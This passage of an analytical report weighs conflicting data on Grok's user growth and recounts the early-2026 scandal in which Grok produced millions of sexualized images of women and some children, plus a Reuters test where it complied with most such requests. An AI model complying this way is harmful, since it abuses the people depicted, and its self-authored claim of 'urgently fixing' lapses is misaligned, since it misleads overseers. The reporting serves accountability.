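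The series also suggests that Grok's share rose, fell and recovered on its way to 15.2%. Reuters compared January 2026 with the month before and with January 2025, which could make the rise look steady. In the March brief, which compares August with February, Blacker wrote that Grok had gone from 12% to over 15%, and in April he put its September share at 8%. If the 12% is for August, as the context suggests, Grok lost a third of its share in a month and didn't recover it until December. This fits Blacker's account in *Anthropic's Hopes of Claude Being a Mass Consumer Product May Be Over*, which Apptopia published in the autumn of 2025, that Gemini's gains had cut short Grok's growth from June to August. Grok would then have made most of its gains for the year by the summer of 2025, and January's record would be about three points above its August level.

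### What the change in share means for the number of users

Between January 2025 and January 2026, Grok's share rose by 13.6 points and ChatGPT's fell by 23.8. Blacker reported that the whole market grew by 152% over the year, so the change in shares doesn't by itself show that people left ChatGPT for Grok. Assuming the 152% refers to the summed daily users of the seven apps in the United States, as the context suggests, the next table converts the shares into relative numbers of users, with the total for January 2025 set at 100.

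| | January 2025 | January 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 69.1 | 114.2 | +45.1 |
| Gemini | 14.7 | 63.5 | +48.8 |
| Grok | 1.6 | 38.3 | +36.7 |
| The other four apps | 14.6 | 36.0 | +21.4 |
| Total | 100.0 | 252.0 | +152.0 |

ChatGPT's app had about 65% more daily users than a year earlier, although its share had fallen by a third. Grok's app had about 24 times as many daily users as a year earlier, but it had only just come out in January 2025. Grok accounted for nearly a quarter of the whole set's growth in daily users, which is a better measure of its rise than the 24-fold increase.

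Blacker wrote in March, however, that ChatGPT's app had lost American daily users for four months in a row, including January. When the largest app shrinks, every other app's share rises a little even if it gains no users. If the seven apps' total daily users did not change between December and January, Grok's rise from 12.0% to 15.2% corresponds to 27% more daily users. The increase would be 20% if the total fell by 5%, and 33% if it grew by 5%.

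## Comparing the claims with other counts

Grok came third in Similarweb's count of web visits and in Apptopia's count of American app users, but fifth in a survey from the same winter. The survey report, *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), found that 8% of American adults use Grok, fewer than use ChatGPT, Gemini, Microsoft Copilot or Meta AI. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), an earlier version of the prospectus for its share sale, gives the company's own user numbers. The table gives Grok's rank on each count from January to March 2026.

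| Source | What it counts | Where and when | Grok's figure | Grok's rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarweb | Website visits | World, January | 3.5% of visits to seven chatbots | Third |
| Moore, from Similarweb data | Unique visitors to websites | World, January | – | Fourth at best |
| Blacker, from Apptopia data | Daily app users | US, January | 15.2% of seven apps | Third |
| Blacker, from Apptopia data | Daily app users | World, February | 6% of seven apps | Probably third |
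| Gottfried and colleagues | Adults who use the chatbot | US, February | 8% of adults | Fifth |
| SpaceX | Monthly users of Grok's AI features | World, end of March | 117 million | Unknown |

Similarweb and Apptopia each supplied the data for two rows, so the six rows come from four independent sources. ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek all had more unique visitors than Grok, so Grok ranked fourth at best on that measure. In Apptopia's worldwide app data, ChatGPT had 57% of daily users, Gemini 25%, Grok 6% and Perplexity about 4%. That leaves about 8% for Claude, Copilot and DeepSeek together, so Grok was third unless one of those three had more than 6%.

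### The survey of American adults

Gottfried, Bishop and their co-authors work at the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan research organization. They surveyed 5,119 adults from February 17 to 23, 2026, and asked which chatbots they "ever use":

| | US adults who use it |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 44% |
| Gemini | 24% |
| Copilot | 17% |
| Meta AI | 14% |
| Grok | 8% |
| Claude | 6% |
| Character.ai | 3% |

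The question was about what people use now, so someone who tried Grok once in 2025 and then stopped should have answered no. But it set no minimum frequency of use, so someone who opens Grok twice a year could have answered yes.

The margin of error for the full sample is 1.6 percentage points, but only half the sample, 2,564 people, answered the question about Grok. The margin is about 1.2 points for a result near 8% in a group of that size. Grok was therefore clearly behind Meta AI, but its two-point lead over Claude was barely larger than the sampling error. The researchers did not ask about DeepSeek or Perplexity. Either could in principle have pushed Grok into sixth place, but both have far fewer American web users than Grok in Similarweb's data.

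Grok was not third in any age group. According to Pew Research Center's *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups* (2026), 10% of people aged 30 to 49 use it, compared with 3% of those 65 and older. Among adults under 30, 9% use Grok, which puts it sixth, behind Claude at 10%.

Pew's survey has its own weaknesses. People may forget which chatbots they use or not know their names, and only about 3% of those originally invited to join Pew's panel answered, although the researchers weight the results to match the population. But the survey doesn't rely on app-store charts or device panels, and it can count people however they reach a chatbot, including those who use Grok only inside X.

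For every 100 adults, the survey found 44 users of ChatGPT, 24 of Gemini and 8 of Grok, which gives Grok 10.5% of the users of these three chatbots, compared with the 17.8% that Reuters reported. Both figures could be right if Grok's users were about 1.8 times as likely as users of the other two to open the phone app on a given day.

Grok also held its place in Apptopia's data on time spent. Blacker reported that people who opened the Grok app in February spent almost 22 minutes a day in it. Copilot's daily users spent 27 minutes in January, but Copilot had only about two thirds as many daily users as Grok. Multiplying users by minutes puts Grok's total about a fifth above Copilot's. This is still an Apptopia estimate, so any error in the firm's user numbers would affect it too.

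### What SpaceX counts as a Grok user

SpaceX reported that about 89 million people used Grok's AI features in the 30 days to December 31, 2025, and about 117 million in the 30 days to March 31, 2026. They were among the company's monthly active users, who numbered 520 million in December and 550 million in March.

The larger totals include people who only read posts on X. SpaceX uses sign-in data to avoid double-counting people who use both X and Grok, and calls the result an estimate. It identifies users of Grok's AI features by the source of their requests to its servers.

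The count of Grok users includes people who use Grok inside X, so asking it a single question there is enough to be counted. SpaceX does not list the AI features that count. Typing a question surely does, but it is unclear whether tapping a Grok-powered button in X would too. SpaceX also does not break its totals down by grok.com, the Grok app and X.

Similarweb data allow a rough estimate of the breakdown. Momentic gives 326 million visits to grok.com for March and an average of 6.6 visits per visitor for September. If people visited equally often in March, the website had about 49 million visitors, and at least 68 million of SpaceX's 117 million users used Grok only in the app or inside X. That second figure would be lower if Similarweb undercounts visitors to grok.com, as it did for most sites in the test by Jansen and colleagues.

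The American numbers also suggest a lot of embedded use. The United States has roughly 270 million adults, so the survey's 8% corresponds to about 22 million people. Similarweb's estimates for May are 7.0 million American users on the web and 4.5 million in the app, or at most 11.5 million people, since anyone who used both is counted twice. Some of the difference must come from the later date and from people who use Grok less than once a month. But Similarweb's figures exclude embedded Grok, which probably accounts for a large part of the rest.

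Social Media Today concluded from the filing that only around 21% of X users were using Grok. That calculation counts all 550 million people as X users, but some of them use only Grok. Some of the 117 million Grok users may never open X, so the percentage of X users who use the Grok built into X could be lower. It also reported that few people pay, with about 1.9 million subscribers to Grok's own plans.

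SpaceX's figure isn't enough to rank Grok because few rivals publish comparable figures. OpenAI reported more than 800 million weekly ChatGPT users in October 2025, and Google reported 950 million monthly Gemini app users in July 2026, so Grok was far behind both. Momentic found no current company figures for Claude, DeepSeek, Perplexity or Copilot's web app.

### The assistants that rankings leave out

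Grok came fifth in the survey, behind ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot and Meta AI. Without Copilot and Meta AI, it would have been third. The survey therefore does little to contradict the ranking in the January claims, but it shows how much that ranking depends on how Similarweb and Apptopia treat these two assistants.

Both firms count Copilot but miss most of its use. According to Momentic, people mainly use Copilot inside Windows, the Edge browser and Microsoft 365. Its website had less than a third of Grok's visits in January, and its consumer app had about two thirds of Grok's daily users in the United States. Yet twice as many American adults told Gottfried and colleagues that they use Copilot as said they use Grok. The questionnaire did not separate the consumer version from the one that employers buy, so the 17% who reported using Copilot probably include many people who use it only at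 work. An advertiser ranking chatbots might leave these people out, but someone estimating how many people rely on each company's AI would want to include them.

Like Grok, Meta AI can be used inside other products, in its case Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, and neither web-visit nor app data count that use separately. Apptopia also left Meta AI's own app out of its American chart until July 2026, and by August the app had passed even Gemini. A fair comparison has to treat embedded use the same way for every assistant, and the survey is the only one of the four sources that includes it for all of them.

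An even wider count could include the AI summaries that appear above search results. In the same survey, 60% of adults said they read these summaries, more than use ChatGPT. Most people wouldn't call a search summary a chatbot, but the same kind of model writes it, and Google now uses these summaries to answer many questions that people might otherwise have put to Gemini or Grok.

Outside the United States, the main omissions are Chinese assistants such as Doubao, which an American survey cannot measure. Grok would drop one place worldwide for each omitted assistant with more users than it had, which was 117 million a month by SpaceX's broad definition. If Copilot, Meta AI and Doubao were all ahead, Grok would have been sixth at best. No source here counts all of these assistants in the same way, so this evidence cannot establish Grok's worldwide rank by number of people.

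### How many people use the apps

Apptopia and Similarweb disagree about the size of the American app market by far more than their rankings suggest. The apps in Apptopia's set had around 11 million daily users between them in March, judging by its figures for Copilot and DeepSeek. In July Apptopia put Meta AI at 2 million daily users and 18%, which implies almost the same total:

$$\frac{2 \text{ million}}{0.18} \approx 11.1 \text{ million}$$

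Similarweb, by contrast, counted 63.7 million American users of ChatGPT's app alone in May.

Part of the gap arises because Apptopia's figure is a daily average, while Similarweb's appears to cover everyone who used the app during the month. Estimating Apptopia's May figure for ChatGPT helps show how much of the gap this explains. Apptopia reported that by August the category, excluding Copilot, was 13.9% below its May peak, which implies a total of 12 to 13 million daily users in May. ChatGPT's share was 42% in February. Even if it had reached half by May, ChatGPT's app would have had at most 6.5 million daily users, about a tenth of Similarweb's monthly number.

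The next table converts Similarweb's 63.7 million users into daily users, assuming different shares of them open the app on an average day.

| Monthly users who open the app on an average day | Daily users | Compared with Apptopia's 6.5 million |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 31.9 million | 4.9 times as many |
| 25% | 15.9 million | 2.5 times as many |
| 10% | 6.4 million | About the same |

The survey suggests which row is realistic. Of the people who use chatbots, 49% said they do so at least once a day, and another 20% several times a week. Those answers cover all chatbots on all devices, so the percentage for a single app should be lower. If 50% of an app's monthly users open it on a given day, the difference between daily and monthly counting reduces a tenfold gap to a factor of five. Even at 25%, a factor of 2.5 remains. The difference in counting would explain the whole gap only if the average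 user opened ChatGPT's app on just three days a month, which is hard to believe because the app has the lowest churn (the proportion of users who stop using it) in Apptopia's own data.

Apptopia's total is probably much too low. The survey found that 24% of adults, or about 65 million people, use a chatbot every day. If Apptopia is right, only about one in five of them opens any of the apps in its set on a typical day, and fewer if some people open two. That is possible, since many people use chatbots on a computer at work.

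Graphite's *AI Is Much Bigger Than You Think* makes it less likely. Using Similarweb data, the marketing agency estimated that Americans had 5.4 billion chatbot sessions a month, 75% of them in phone apps. That is about 135 million app sessions a day, so 11 million people would each have to open an app about twelve times a day to reach that total.

Graphite's estimate can't show that Similarweb is right, because it relies on Similarweb's data. The agency acknowledged that it could not test the app data and that its business benefits if AI looks big. It compared Similarweb's worldwide figures for ChatGPT with OpenAI's announcement of more than 800 million weekly users. Similarweb's figures were 133 million weekly users on Android, 310 million weekly users on iPhones and 459 million monthly visits to the website, which add up to 902 million. The sum mixes weekly and monthly figures and counts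 many people twice, so the match is looser than it looks, but it still puts Similarweb in the right range.

### What the gap means for Grok's share

Apptopia's shares would still be right if its estimates were too low by the same factor for every app, but the May figures suggest that the factor varies. Blacker (2026) gave Grok 10.6% of American daily users that month, or about 1.3 million people. Similarweb estimated that Grok had 4.5 million users over the whole month. Together, these figures imply that the average Grok user opened the app on about nine days, which is plausible. The same comparison for ChatGPT implies three days or fewer.

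Similarweb's estimates for the seven apps add up to 103.8 million, of which Grok had 4.3%. Apptopia's share for Grok was two and a half times as high, even though its set of apps probably included Meta AI by then, which lowers the other apps' shares.

Grok's users may really have been more active. Blacker classed 57% of them as high-frequency users, the second-highest proportion among the major chatbots. But he also reported that Grok's churn rate in February was 36%, against 25% for ChatGPT, so people probably didn't open Grok three times as often. Either Apptopia overestimates Grok relative to ChatGPT, or Similarweb underestimates it, and neither company has published a count that would settle which.

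If the whole discrepancy in May was Apptopia's error, and the same error affected January, Grok's January share would have been about 6% instead of 15.2%. This is an extreme case, since it assumes that Grok's users were no more active than anyone else's. But the plausible range is clearly wider than the two or three points that Apptopia's stated margin of 20% would allow.

Grok's rank among the apps is also less certain than Apptopia's data alone suggested. In Similarweb's May figures, Grok's app was fifth, behind ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Perplexity, and barely ahead of Copilot. Claude had grown enormously since January and Grok had lost users, so the May figures do not establish the order in January. Perplexity's lead over Grok is harder to explain, because Similarweb gave it 5.8 million app users to Grok's 4.5 million, while Apptopia had put its share below 2% in February, when Grok's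 was over 15%. Grok's third place among American apps in January therefore rests on Apptopia's estimates alone, and Similarweb's May data for the same market do not fit them well.

The sources agree much more closely about growth. Between December and March, SpaceX's count of Grok users rose by 31% and Similarweb's count of visits to grok.com rose by 20%. Apptopia's figure for Grok's share of American daily users rose from 12% in December to more than 15% in February. A company's server records, a device panel and a model built on app-store charts are unlikely to share an error, so Grok almost certainly gained users that winter, whatever its exact share.

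## The sexualized-image scandal and the response to it

Grok gained many of its new users during a scandal. From late December 2025, people on X asked Grok's account to undress women and children in photographs, and the account posted the results publicly. The web-visit and app figures exclude these requests because people made them through the version of Grok embedded in X, but the publicity may have led people to the website and the app.

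### The events on X

Complaints that Grok would remove women's clothes in pictures go back to May 2025, and xAI added a "spicy" mode for sexual content that August. In December, X let all its users make and edit images with Grok. Holyrood, a Scottish political magazine, dates the launch to December 29. Both the requests to Grok's account and its replies were public, so anyone, including the person in the photograph, could see the altered version.

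Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) reported in a New York Times investigation, *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, that interest surged on December 31, when Musk shared a picture Grok had made of him in a bikini. Grok's account had posted 311,762 images in the previous nine days, and it posted more than 4.4 million, about 14 times as many, in the nine days from December 31 to January 8. Musk's post probably doesn't explain the whole increase, since the new feature was only two days old when he posted.

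Some of the women in the pictures were actresses, musicians or influencers, and others appeared to be ordinary X users. One was Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's sons. According to TechSpot (2026), she told the Guardian that his supporters had undressed a picture of her as a child.

By January 3, Grok's account had posted that "we" had found "lapses in safeguards" and were "urgently fixing them" (Fatimah, 2026, *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images*). The chatbot normally writes that account's posts, so this one is poor evidence that anyone at xAI had found a fault or was working on it. An X spokesperson held users responsible, saying that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would "suffer the same consequences as if they upload illegal content." xAI answered many journalists' questions with "Legacy Media Lies."

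### How many images the account posted

Four estimates of the scale appeared in January. The nonprofit AI Forensics published an early one, *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *Musk's Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) reported a 24-hour count by Genevieve Oh, who researches deepfakes (realistic fake images of real people). The other two came from Conger and colleagues and from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a nonprofit that studies online hate and disinformation. Musk had sued CCDH in 2023 over its research on X. A court dismissed the case, and an appeal was pending in January.

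| Who counted | Images examined | What they looked for | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Forensics | More than 20,000, December 25 to January 1 | People in minimal clothing | 53% of images |
| Oh | The account's posts over 24 hours, January 5 to 6 | Sexually suggestive or nudifying images | About 6,700 an hour |
| Conger and colleagues | 525,000, January 1 to 7 | Sexualized images of women | At least 41%, or 1.8 million of 4.4 million |
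| CCDH | A random sample of 20,000, December 29 to January 8 | Sexualized images of women, men or children | 65%, or 3.0 million of 4.6 million |

Conger and colleagues and CCDH roughly agree on how many images the account posted, so the gap between 1.8 and 3.0 million comes mostly from what they counted. Conger's team at The New York Times used one AI model to find images containing women and another to judge whether those images were sexual, then checked a selection by eye. They call their result conservative. CCDH counted any image of a person in a sexual position, in revealing clothing such as underwear or swimwear, or covered in fluid meant to look sexual. It found that 12,995 of the 20,000 images it sampled met that definition, according to its table in The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*.

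CCDH's estimate of three million sexualized images includes any that were made with consent, such as a swimsuit picture that an adult requested of herself. CCDH cautioned that it had not examined the original photographs or the requests, or determined whether anyone had consented, according to Particle's *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*. Nobody therefore knows how many of the images were nonconsensual.

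The New York Times estimate averages about 8,300 sexualized images of women an hour and CCDH's about 11,400 of anyone, so Oh's 6,700 is the lowest of the three rates. But her percentage is the highest, with TechSpot reporting that she classed 85% of Grok's images as sexualized. If that percentage covers the same 24 hours as her hourly rate, the account was posting about 7,900 images an hour, while the figures from Conger and colleagues imply an average of more than 20,000. Either January 5 was a quiet day or Oh captured only some of the posts. In either case, applying her 85% to all 4.4 million images would be a mistake.

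Oh also found that the other five leading websites for such images produced a combined 79 an hour. Even if her definition was broad, Grok's account produced far more than they did.

CCDH identified 101 sexualized images of children in its sample, about one in 200. Applying that proportion to the account's whole output gives its estimate for the eleven days:

$$\frac{101}{20{,}000} \times 4.62 \text{ million} \approx 23{,}300$$

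The estimate is based on only 101 images, so sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, wrote of "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse material. That overstates the evidence, because 23,000 is the middle of the range and because CCDH's definition includes swimwear images, which the law does not always treat as abuse material. AI Forensics' figure for young people is higher, at 2% of images, but it includes everyone who looked 18 or younger, whether or not the image was sexualized, and it relies on Gemini's age estimates.

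Musk said on January 14 that he was "not aware of any naked underage images generated by Grok." CCDH's finding does not contradict him, since an image could meet its definition without nudity, but his critics were making a broader charge. On January 15, 29 of the 101 images of children were still publicly accessible on X, according to Holyrood.

All four estimates cover only what Grok's account posted publicly. They exclude what people made privately on the website and in the app, some of which was worse. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that works against child abuse imagery, said people had used the Grok app to make sexual imagery of children aged 11 to 13, Indicator reported.

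### What X and xAI restricted

X first stopped Grok's account from making images for people who didn't pay, on January 8 according to Conger and colleagues, or January 9 according to Holyrood. Time zones may explain the difference. The number of images fell sharply, but paying users could still request the same things, and everyone could still use a separate image-editing button on X. Futurism noted that Grok's website still produced more explicit material for free.

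On January 14, X said that Grok's account would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. The rule applied to "all users, including paid subscribers," X said, as quoted in PC Gamer's *EU investigating Grok and X over whether it made citizens 'collateral damage'*. X also announced further blocks in places where such images are illegal, but did not name the places.

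Accounts differ on how far the January 14 rule reached. In *UK regulator says its X deepfake probe will continue*, Muvija M (2026) reported that xAI said it had restricted all Grok users, which seems to include those on the website and the app. Ofcom (2026), the British media regulator, described the change as one to "the Grok account." Conger and colleagues checked and found that the app and the website still let people make sexual content in private. On X, the account mostly ignored requests for bikinis and produced leotards and one-piece swimsuits instead.

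The best evidence on the separate chatbot is a test that Reuters published on February 3 in Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026). Nine reporters in the United States and Britain uploaded clothed photographs of themselves and one another, and asked Grok to put the people in them into sexually provocative or humiliating poses. The reporters had agreed to take part, but they told Grok that the people in the pictures had not consented. The Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* gives the results:

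| | Requests | Sexualized images produced | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 14 to 16 | 55 | 45 | 82% |
| January 27 to 28 | 43 | 29 | 67% |

In 31 of the first 45 cases, the reporters had also warned Grok that the person was particularly vulnerable. In 17, they had said they would use the images to degrade the person. The lower rate in the second round might mean that xAI had tightened Grok's restrictions, but with so few requests, a difference of this size could also be chance. xAI didn't answer Reuters' questions about it. When Grok produced nothing, the reason was often unclear, and it called a request inappropriate only seven times.

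The journalists' 98 requests show that the private chatbot had no working rule against sexualized images two weeks after X announced one for the public account. ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama refused identical or nearly identical requests every time, so other AI companies had found ways to block them. The test does not show how often ordinary users used Grok this way. The reporters also did not ask for full nudity or explicit sex acts, so it is unknown from the test whether Grok would have produced images that break American law on intimate deepfakes.

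By March 19, xAI had also restricted image generation on Grok's website and app to paying subscribers. The paywall reduced the number of people who could make images, but by itself it did not limit what subscribers could make. In June, Wired found dozens of nonconsensual sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American elected official on grok.com, according to Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026). Guides to getting around the restrictions were circulating openly.

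### National blocks and investigations

Indonesia blocked Grok from January 10 to February 1, Malaysia from January 11 to January 23, and the Philippines from January 16 to January 21. Malaysia lifted its block after X announced additional safety measures, and the Philippines after xAI promised to remove certain tools. The blocks were too short to lower Grok's worldwide figures for long.

Britain threatened stronger action. Prime Minister Keir Starmer said on January 9 that all options were on the table, which could have included a ban on X, and Musk accused the British government of wanting "any excuse for censorship." On January 12, the regulator Ofcom opened a formal investigation under the Online Safety Act, which requires social networks to assess the risk of illegal content and protect users from it. Ofcom called X's January 14 restrictions "a welcome development" but continued its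 investigation.

Ofcom decided on February 3 that xAI was outside its jurisdiction in this case, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications determined xAI out of jurisdiction*. The relevant duties apply to services where users can encounter other users' content, which describes X much better than a private conversation with a chatbot. The investigation therefore covers X, where the restrictions were strictest, but not the separate website and app, where Reuters had just found that Grok still complied with requests for sexualized images.

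The case was still open at the start of December 2026. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), its page on the case, records that the regulator narrowed the investigation on October 14 to X's duties on illegal content. Ofcom had found that some accounts could see pornography on X without proving their age, a fault it said was not directly related to the reports about Grok. X fixed the fault after Ofcom raised it. Ofcom has made no finding on the remaining duties and has not issued a provisional notice, which must come before a final decision. If it finds a breach, it can fine the company up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the most serious cases, it can ask a court to order internet providers to block the site.

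The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) reported that Ofcom had disclosed new restrictions on Grok in October as well. It gave no details, and Ofcom's case page mentions none.

The European Commission opened its own case on January 26 under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. It is investigating whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok to its service, and whether X sent the Commission a risk assessment before doing so (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). X had already announced its restrictions, but an official told reporters that they had not convinced the Commission, according to a Guardian article republished by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

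Vergnolle studied X's three annual risk reports and found that none mentioned Grok as a risk. One rated the spread of child sexual abuse material on X as a "low risk item." If her reading is right, the Commission has a strong case on the first issue, though X could argue that Grok is a separate service that did not belong in the reports. Vergnolle considers that argument weak because Grok is so closely integrated into X. On December 3, she still described the case as undecided. An EU ban on AI tools for undressing people took effect the same week.

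The Commission fined X €120 million in late 2025 for breaches separate from the Grok case, including misleading blue checkmarks, as Cook and Chan (2026) explained in *EU vows to defend its stand against X*. X is challenging the fine in court with the support of the US Justice Department.

Authorities in Canada, France and Ireland also investigated the images. Canada's privacy commissioner concluded in June that Grok had violated the country's privacy law. French ministers reported Grok's output to prosecutors on January 2, and investigators searched X's Paris offices on February 3. The prosecutors summoned Musk to a hearing in April, but he did not attend, and they said they could continue without him. In Ireland, police had 244 investigations into Grok images by March, about half of them related to child abuse material, and the data protection authority opened a separate inquiry.

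### American states and the lawsuits

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation on January 14. He also sent a cease-and-desist letter, according to Android Headlines. On January 23, 35 state attorneys general called on xAI to stop Grok from making sexual deepfakes.

Ten months later, on November 23, Virginia and Oregon sued SpaceX, X and the AI company, by then called SpaceXSI, as Rankin (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*. Rankin does not report an outcome of the Californian investigation. Both states argue under their consumer protection laws that the companies misled the public about Grok's safeguards. Virginia seeks $2,500 for each willful violation, any profits from the alleged violations, and an order against further ones. Oregon's requests are similar.

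Virginia's attorney general, Jay Jones, claims that the companies removed standard safeguards to push a "lagging product" to tens of millions of new users. He points to published instructions that told Grok to "assume good intent" and stated that words such as "teenage" did not necessarily mean a person was underage. He also calls X's January statements about its restrictions false or misleading, because people could still make the images on the website and in the app. He argues that the paywall merely made the images profitable.

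No court has yet ruled on these allegations. They draw heavily on news reports, so they don't independently confirm what journalists found. The state would need evidence about downloads and visits to show that the images brought Grok new users.

SpaceXSI replied that sexual content involving minors was "abhorrent" and that explicit images of real people made without their consent had no place on X or in Grok. It said it had promptly tightened its protections when "bad actors" found ways to misuse the image tool, and that people who made such material should be prosecuted. Reuters' January tests seem inconsistent with the claim of prompt action, at least for the separate chatbot.

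Private lawsuits had begun much earlier, with St. Clair suing xAI in New York on January 15. Three teenagers from Tennessee sued on March 16 over abuse images that a Grok user had made from pictures of them, and the city of Baltimore filed a consumer protection case on March 25. Jess Asato, a British member of parliament, sued in June over fake sexualized images of herself.

xAI has also gone to court as the plaintiff. In July it sued a South Carolina man whom it accused of using Grok to generate child sexual abuse material, its first lawsuit against a user over such images, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*. xAI's case treats the user as responsible for what Grok makes, while the people suing xAI hold the company responsible for building a tool that makes it. A court could find both at fault.

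## Working out what caused the growth

News of the undressed pictures probably led many of the people who downloaded the Grok app in early January to do so. That news can't explain most of the year's growth, because the app already had about four fifths as many daily American users in December as in January. The cause of the earlier growth is much less clear. Nate Elliott, an Emarketer analyst quoted by Reuters, mainly suspected promotion inside X, but the evidence for that is mixed.

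### How much of the growth came before January

Grok's app had about 24 times as many American daily users in January 2026 as a year earlier, while ChatGPT's had about 65% more. Both figures depend on the assumption that the 152% market growth Blacker reported covers the same seven apps as the market shares. His February brief doesn't specify the country, apps or unit for that growth, but his later briefs make the assumption reasonable. In April he defined share by daily users among the "top seven apps". In May he gave the growth in daily users for the American market, and added three more apps only for worldwide figures.

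Even if the assumption is wrong and the market did not grow at all, Grok's daily users would have multiplied by 9.5. The result for ChatGPT is less certain, because its app gained users only if the market grew by more than 53%.

The overall growth in chatbot use explains little of Grok's rise. If Grok had kept its 1.6% share, its daily users would have grown 2.5-fold rather than 24-fold. But the starting point was unusually low, because Americans could not download the app until partway through January 2025, according to Appfigures' *Elon's ChatGPT Competitor Finally Got Its Own App* (2025).

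Comparing January 2026 with December avoids that problem. Grok's share was 12.0% in December. If the seven apps had the same combined number of daily users in both months, Grok already had 79% of its January users in December. The scandal began too late in December to have much effect on that month's average.

Web visits had also been rising since October. If they had kept growing at their average rate for the previous three months, grok.com would have had about 313 million visits in January, close to Similarweb's estimate of 314.0 million. If they had instead kept adding the same number each month, the total would have been about 303 million, and the scandal or something else new that month could have accounted for the other 11 million. Gemini's and Claude's visits grew faster than Grok's in January without a comparable scandal.

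### The surge in app downloads

The app's growth did speed up in January. The next table compares the app with the website, using Similarweb's worldwide estimates. The app figures come from two Aigazine reports, one for December and one for January.

| | November to December | December to January |
|---|---|---|
| Visits to grok.com | +15.7% | +15.8% |
| Monthly active users of the app | +13.8% | +29% |
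| Downloads of the app | +11.7% | +43% |

In January, the Grok app went from about 47 million monthly users to just over 60 million. At December's growth rate it would have reached about 53 million, so roughly half of the gain was above the earlier trend. Apptopia's *SpaceX IPO deep dive on Grok and X* also shows growth speeding up over a longer period, with the app's worldwide daily use rising 29% in the last quarter of 2025 and 56% in the first quarter of 2026.

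The timing fits the scandal closely. Kantrowitz, citing Apptopia, reported that Grok's downloads rose from around 500,000 a day in late December to nearly 1 million in early January. Shortly after X's first restrictions, Molla reported in *Grok has been climbing Apple and Google's app store rankings* that Grok had also risen from 44th to 4th place in Apple's app store and from 62nd to 13th in Google's. She measured the Apple climb from the day after Christmas, when people setting up new phones probably download many other apps, so part of it may have been seasonal.

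The season can't explain much of the rise in downloads, though. *Another Billion Dollar Month*, Ariel's review for the app-research firm Appfigures, reports that combined downloads of the ten most downloaded apps rose only 6% in January. ChatGPT had its best month ever, with 56 million downloads. Grok entered the monthly top ten of Apple's store for the first time, in ninth place with 7 million.

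The surge may also have been brief. *Elon Musk's xAI mission tried to boost users*, a Washington Post investigation by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, cited an estimate from the research firm Sensor Tower that average daily downloads were 72% higher from January 1 to 19 than in the same period of December. Similarweb estimated an increase of only 43% for the whole month. If the two estimates are comparable, downloads were back near their December level for the last twelve days of January. This is only a hint, because the estimates come from different firms, but we would expect the same pattern from a burst of curiosity.

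The website also showed signs of attracting curious newcomers. Salis, also citing Similarweb, reported on Aigazine that new visitors made up 53.79% of grok.com's audience in January, their first majority since March 2025. The number of new visitors had risen 74.83% since December.

New visitors rose by 75% while visits rose by only 16%, which could happen if many of the new visitors came only once or twice. For example, if grok.com had 40 new and 60 returning visitors in December, and the number of returning visitors stayed the same, a 75% increase would give 70 new visitors in January, or 54% of a total of 130. The site would then have had 30% more visitors but only 16% more visits, so the average visitor would have come about 11% less often.

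Some of these visitors were new to the website but not to Grok. Similarweb tracks devices, so someone who had used Grok inside X for a year, or who had just bought a new phone, could count as a new visitor.

### Publicity, sexual images and ordinary images

People could have come to Grok because they saw it in the news, wanted to make sexual images, or wanted a free tool for pictures and videos of any kind. Publicity should produce a burst of downloads that fades with the news. Demand for sexual images should last until xAI blocks them. Demand for ordinary pictures and videos should continue after such a block, but may not last if xAI ends free access.

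The January burst looks most like the result of publicity, but X's restrictions gave people another reason to switch to the app or the website. Gold reports in *After 'Digital Undressing' Criticism, Elon Musk's Grok Limits Some Image Generation* that the website and the app still made images and videos for free after X began charging for images from Grok's account. People who moved there from X would add to the app and web figures without being new to Grok. This could have prolonged the surge, but downloads had started rising before X introduced the charge.

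Publicity about the scandal can't have caused the growth before January, but sexual content could have. An employee who worked with Grok's image generator told Siddiqui and colleagues that requests to undress someone were common from the spring of 2025, and estimated that Grok complied about 90% of the time. Some people may have come to Grok for such images long before journalists wrote about them. But web visits fell in August 2025, when xAI added its "spicy" mode, and again in September.

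X's rule against revealing pictures of real people can't be used to estimate how many users wanted sexual images, because xAI didn't enforce it everywhere. Reuters' reporters could still get such images from the separate chatbot in most of their attempts. If xAI had enforced the rule everywhere, use of the website and the app should have dropped by roughly the amount that depended on sexual images.

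There was also plenty of ordinary demand. In a poll for Epoch AI's *The changing drivers of LLM adoption* (2025), 17% of Americans who had used AI in the past week had used it for multimedia. Grok Imagine, xAI's image and video tool, was good enough to attract them. Version 1.0 entered a blind comparison of video generators in first place, according to *xAI's Cost-Effective Video Generator*. That ranking is evidence of the tool's quality, but it doesn't show how many people joined Grok to use it.

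#### What people did on the website

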